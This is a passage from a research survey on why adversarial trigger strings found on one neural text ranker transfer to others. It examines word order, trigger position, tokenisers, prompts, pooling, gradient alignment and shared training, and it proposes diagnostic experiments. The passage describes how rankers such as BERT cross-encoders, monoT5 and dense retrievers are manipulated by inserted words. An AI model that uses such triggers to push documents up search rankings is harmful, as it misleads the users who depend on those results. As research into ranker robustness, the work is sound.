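How much word order matters to a ranker depends on its training. In *The Role of Complex NLP in Transformers for Text Ranking?*, Rau and Kamps (2022) shuffled the tokens within each query and each passage. The nDCG of a BERT cross-encoder trained on normal text fell from 0.690 to 0.518, not far above BM25's 0.480. When they trained it on shuffled text, it reached 0.667, and a version without position information reached 0.663.

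A BERT cross-encoder can rank well without using word order, but one trained in the usual way still uses it. If a shuffled trigger works as well as the original, the individual words are probably responsible. If it works less well, the reason is harder to identify, because shuffling a fluent sentence both breaks up its phrases and makes the text look unnatural. A string of tokens found by gradient search isn't grammatical to begin with, so a drop there more likely means that the search fitted each token to its position. The tester should shuffle whole words, leave the rest of the document unchanged and average the results over several orders.

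Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of position on MiniLM by moving the same triggers and changing nothing else. When they added the query itself to the lowest-ranked passages, 81.8% reached the top 100 with the query at the start, 64.8% in the middle and 61.8% at the end. PAT's triggers did slightly better at the end (17.2%) than at the start (15.2%), and worst in the middle (9.6%). Without the constraints on naturalness, PAT's triggers did best at the start. The best position therefore depends on the trigger as well as the ranker.

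This may help explain a conflict in the evidence on dense retrievers. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built pairs of documents that differed in one respect and compared their scores over 250 queries. Every retriever they tested for position scored a document higher when the sentence with the answer came at the start. Parry and colleagues, however, found that added words worked best on TAS-B at the end or in random places. Those words were unrelated to the queries, so placing them first may have lowered the passage's score more by pushing its relevant text back. A tester can check this by putting neutral words of the same length at the start and the trigger at the end.

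Fayyaz and colleagues also found that retrievers score an answer sentence higher on its own than when other text follows it. Any added text may therefore lower a document's score on a dense retriever, and a trigger has to overcome that loss before the document can rise in the ranking.

The same study found that retrievers preferred documents that used the same form of a name as the query. In the paraphrase test, if a synonym replaces a query word and the document drops in rank, this preference for exact matches may be the cause. It is better to paraphrase the query words and the other words separately.

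A tester can replace "tornadoes" with "cyclones" in a trigger like "earthquakes, childbirth, tornadoes", since a list of words can't be paraphrased the way a sentence can. If the new word works on both rankers, the subject matters more than the exact token. If the trigger is a whole sentence and still works after being paraphrased, the tester should ask people whether it made the document more relevant before calling its success a weakness in the rankers.

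### Tokenisers, prompts and pooling

The best evidence on tokenisers comes from text classification. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) built 63 classifiers and varied one factor at a time. They compared each result with transfer between two training runs of the same model. With one attack on news articles, a different kind of tokenisation lowered transfer by 29 percentage points, a different architecture by 20, different word vectors by 9 and a different depth by 7. With another attack the order was the same, but the largest loss was only 3 points.

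Those classifiers differ much more in how they read text, as words, fragments or single characters, than two rankers that both use fragments. Results from Bigdeli and colleagues suggest that tokenisation has a smaller effect on transfer between rankers. DistilRoBERTa splits text differently from BERT, while MiniLM and ELECTRA use BERT's vocabulary. Brittle-BERT's tokens kept most of their success on DistilRoBERTa, though less than on ELECTRA. The different tokeniser may have reduced transfer, but it didn't prevent it.

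Capitalising a trigger can show whether tokenisation affects how it works. The common "uncased" version of BERT converts all text to lower case, so "Tornadoes" and "tornadoes" are identical to it, but T5 may split them differently. If capitalising the trigger changes its effect on monoT5 but not on BERT, the T5 tokens matter. A stronger test is to repeat the search for triggers using only words that both tokenisers keep whole. If the new triggers transfer better and work just as well on the source ranker, tokenisation was probably part of the problem.

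To test whether the prompt makes a trigger work, the tester should keep the model fixed and change only the wording around the query and document. This is easy with an LLM reranker. Because monoT5 was trained with one fixed prompt, a new prompt would also make it a worse ranker, so the tester has to train a second copy with different wording. The trigger "information:" works on monoT5 but not on the encoder models, which fits a prompt effect, but nobody has trained the second copy needed to test this.

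Pooling turns the token vectors into whatever the ranker compares. On ColBERT, a tester can list which document token each query token matches before and after adding the trigger. If no query token matches the trigger, any change in score must come from the vectors of neighbouring words. Parry and colleagues don't report this check for the near-synonyms of "relevant" that had little effect on ColBERT.

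Different pooling methods did little to protect the retrievers in the study by Fayyaz and colleagues from repeated query words at the start of a short text. Contriever averages its token vectors, while most of the other single-vector retrievers use the vector of a special marker, and both kinds preferred short documents and early answers. A harder test compared two documents. One began with the name from the query, written twice, followed by a sentence that mentioned the name without giving the answer. The other contained the answer between unrelated sentences. Six single-vector retrievers preferred the document with the answer at most 2.4% of the time, compared with 7.6% for ColBERTv2 and 8.0% for ReasonIR-8B, a much larger model.

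### Gradient alignment and a substitute for it

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, give a simple mathematical account of transfer between classifiers. Written for ranking scores, it starts with the gradients $g_S$ and $g_T$ of the source and target scores with respect to the same input. A search that can change the input by a small distance $\epsilon$ gains most on the source by moving along $g_S$. The gain on the target is then approximately

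$$\Delta s_T\approx\epsilon\,\frac{g_S^\top g_T}{\lVert g_S\rVert}=\epsilon\,\lVert g_T\rVert\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A direct search on the target would gain $\epsilon\lVert g_T\rVert$, so the transferred change achieves a fraction $\cos\theta$ of that. If the cosine is 0.2, it gains a fifth as much. If it is negative, the target score falls. The size of $g_T$ matters separately, because a very sensitive target can respond strongly even when the alignment is poor.

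Demontis and colleagues add that transfer also depends on the stability of the source model. A search on an irregular model can end at a peak that would disappear if the model were trained on a different sample of the same data. Their experiments on digits, malware and faces supported this. To check for this problem in a ranker, one can retrain the source with different starting weights and try the trigger on the new version. If the trigger fails there, the search probably overfitted to one training run, and that alone can explain a failure on the target, without reference to its tokeniser or architecture. Some variation between training runs is normal. Two of Liu and colleagues' BERT rankers that differed only in their random seeds shared just 75.3% of their top-ten passages.

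Xing and colleagues say StealthRank transfers less well between LLMs because it overfits to the source model's token preferences. They don't report a test on a retrained source model.

The cosine between two models' gradients works for images because both models receive the same pixels. Text rankers first turn tokens into vectors, and the gradients are taken with respect to those vectors. If one tokeniser produces three tokens and the other six, the gradients have different numbers of entries. Even when the tokens match, the gradients differ in size because MiniLM uses 384 numbers per token and BERT-base uses 768.

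The cosine between two rankers' gradients is meaningful mainly when both rankers started from the same pretrained network. Even if they share a vocabulary and vector size, their coordinates may not correspond. For example, renumbering the 768 coordinates of BERT's token vectors and adjusting the rest of the network to match would leave every document's score the same but change the cosine with another model's gradient. Even for rankers that started from the same network, the cosine describes only small changes to the token vectors, and swapping one word for another is a large change.

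A practical substitute is to compare how much single words help on each ranker. For a word $w$ and a ranker $M$, the average gain over a set $P$ of query-document pairs is

$$G_M(w)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(q,d)\in P}\left[s_M(q,d\oplus w)-s_M(q,d)\right]$$

The tester computes this for several hundred ordinary words, always in the same position, and correlates $G_S$ with $G_T$ across the words. Tokenisers and vector sizes no longer matter, because both rankers receive the same text. For monoT5, the difference between the raw scores for "true" and "false" works better than the probability, which barely changes near 0 or 1. For a listwise LLM, the tester has to use rank changes instead.

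If the relation between the two sets of gains is roughly linear, the expected gain on the target for a word that is $z$ standard deviations above average on the source is

$$\mu_T+\rho\,\sigma_T\,z$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation, and $\mu_T$ and $\sigma_T$ are the mean and standard deviation of the gains on the target. Suppose a typical word lowers the target score by 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the search picks a word with $z=3$. With $\rho=0.3$ the expected gain is 0.35, and with $\rho=0$ it is −0.1. A search picks extreme words, so even a weak correlation can produce transfer.

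In Parry and colleagues' results, the 2019 rank changes for the eight words and phrases tabulated earlier have a correlation of about −0.5 between monoT5 and Electra and 0.7 between Electra and TAS-B. Eight items, each at the best setting for its ranker, are far too few for a firm estimate.

Noise lowers the correlation, so the tester should also split the queries in half and correlate the source's gains in one half with its gains in the other. A correlation of 0.4 between rankers is stronger evidence of a real difference if the source's two halves correlate at 0.95 than if they correlate at 0.5. Calculating the correlation separately for words related and unrelated to the query also helps, since all of the agreement could come from both rankers rewarding words that match the query. Words can also interact, so the sum of single-word gains may not predict the effect of a whole trigger well.

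### Which causes have experiments isolated?

Two rankers share a teacher if both learned from the same model's scores or rankings. Liu and colleagues come closest to isolating a teacher's influence. Their copies of MiniLM and BERT-large had the same design and starting model, and apparently differed only in which ranker supplied the training lists. Using the copy trained on the target's own lists helped a lot when the target was MiniLM but very little when it was BERT-large. Neither comparison tests two rankers that share a teacher, and each copy seems to come from a single training run.

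Training on MS MARCO is neither sufficient nor necessary for transfer. Liu and colleagues found three kinds of string on one MS MARCO cross-encoder. The kind that was strongest on that ranker put no passages in MiniLM's top 100, and the other two put only 0.8% and 3.8% there. But tokens that Chen and colleagues found on a model trained only on Natural Questions did work on MiniLM, perhaps because many matched the query. Changing the training data also changes how well the source model ranks. In *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (2024), a copy trained with Natural Questions queries had a mean reciprocal rank 25.7% lower than one trained with MS MARCO queries. Worse triggers from such a copy could be due to its lower accuracy as much as to its different training data.

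The evidence on backbones has similar problems. In *PRADA*, both the source and the target started from BERT, so its results can't show how much sharing a backbone helped. Wang and colleagues found trigger words on some of the same subjects in both collections, which could be due to BERT's pretraining. But their 200 ClueWeb09 queries included 8 about nature, 14 about ethnicity and roughly 24 about diseases, so some of these subjects could also have come from the data.

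| Proposed cause | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Query matching | Lu and colleagues disabled matching heads | Isolated within MiniLM, inferred as a cause of transfer |
| Position | Liu and colleagues moved the same triggers | Isolated on MiniLM |
| Learning from the target's rankings | Copies of MiniLM and BERT-large | Largely isolated, with a clear effect on only one of two targets |
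| A common teacher | TAS-B and Electra respond similarly | Inferred |
| MS MARCO training | Some MS MARCO rankers share triggers and others don't | Inferred |
| Common backbone | Electra agrees more with TAS-B than with monoT5 | Inferred |
| Tokeniser | Yuan and colleagues varied it alone | Isolated for classifiers, inferred for rankers |
| Prompt wording | Triggers fail under a new prompt on the same LLM | Inferred, because other settings also changed |
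| Pooling | ColBERT responds little to near-synonyms | Inferred |
| Overfitting to the source | Demontis and colleagues compared simple and complex models | Supported for classifiers, inferred for rankers |

### A shared weakness or separate flaws?

Triggers may transfer because rankers learn the same imperfect measure of relevance, so a search on one ranker finds a weakness in all of them. Three results fit this explanation. Copied queries succeeded on every embedding model and reranker that Tamber and Lin tested, and eight retrievers scored repeated names above an answer. A copy of MiniLM also produced better triggers for ELECTRA and DistilRoBERTa, although neither had supplied any of the copy's training data.

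The other possible explanation is that each ranker has its own flaws, and a trigger found on one works on another only by coincidence or because it contains query words. This would explain why "pertinent" helps on Electra but not on monoT5, why the four sizes of monoT5 respond so differently to the same phrases, and why passages optimised for one dense retriever almost never work on another.

A shared weakness and separate flaws mostly explain different kinds of trigger. The case for a shared weakness is strong when the trigger contains words related to the query, although even a good ranker should reward such words. For words unrelated to the query, separate flaws explain more of the results, but not all of them. Parry and colleagues' words were unrelated to the queries, yet they moved documents in the same direction in Electra and TAS-B too often for coincidence to be a good explanation.

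Universal triggers without query words could better separate the readings. A tester would find several on one BERT cross-encoder and try them on three others: the same ranker trained again, one with a new backbone and the same data, and one with the same backbone and new data. If the triggers do no better than random words even on the retrained ranker, the flaws come from a single training run. If they work on the ranker with the new backbone, that would point to the training data, while success with the new data would point to pretraining. None of the studies above ran this comparison, so it is unclear whether "tornadoes" reflects something BERT learned in pretraining.
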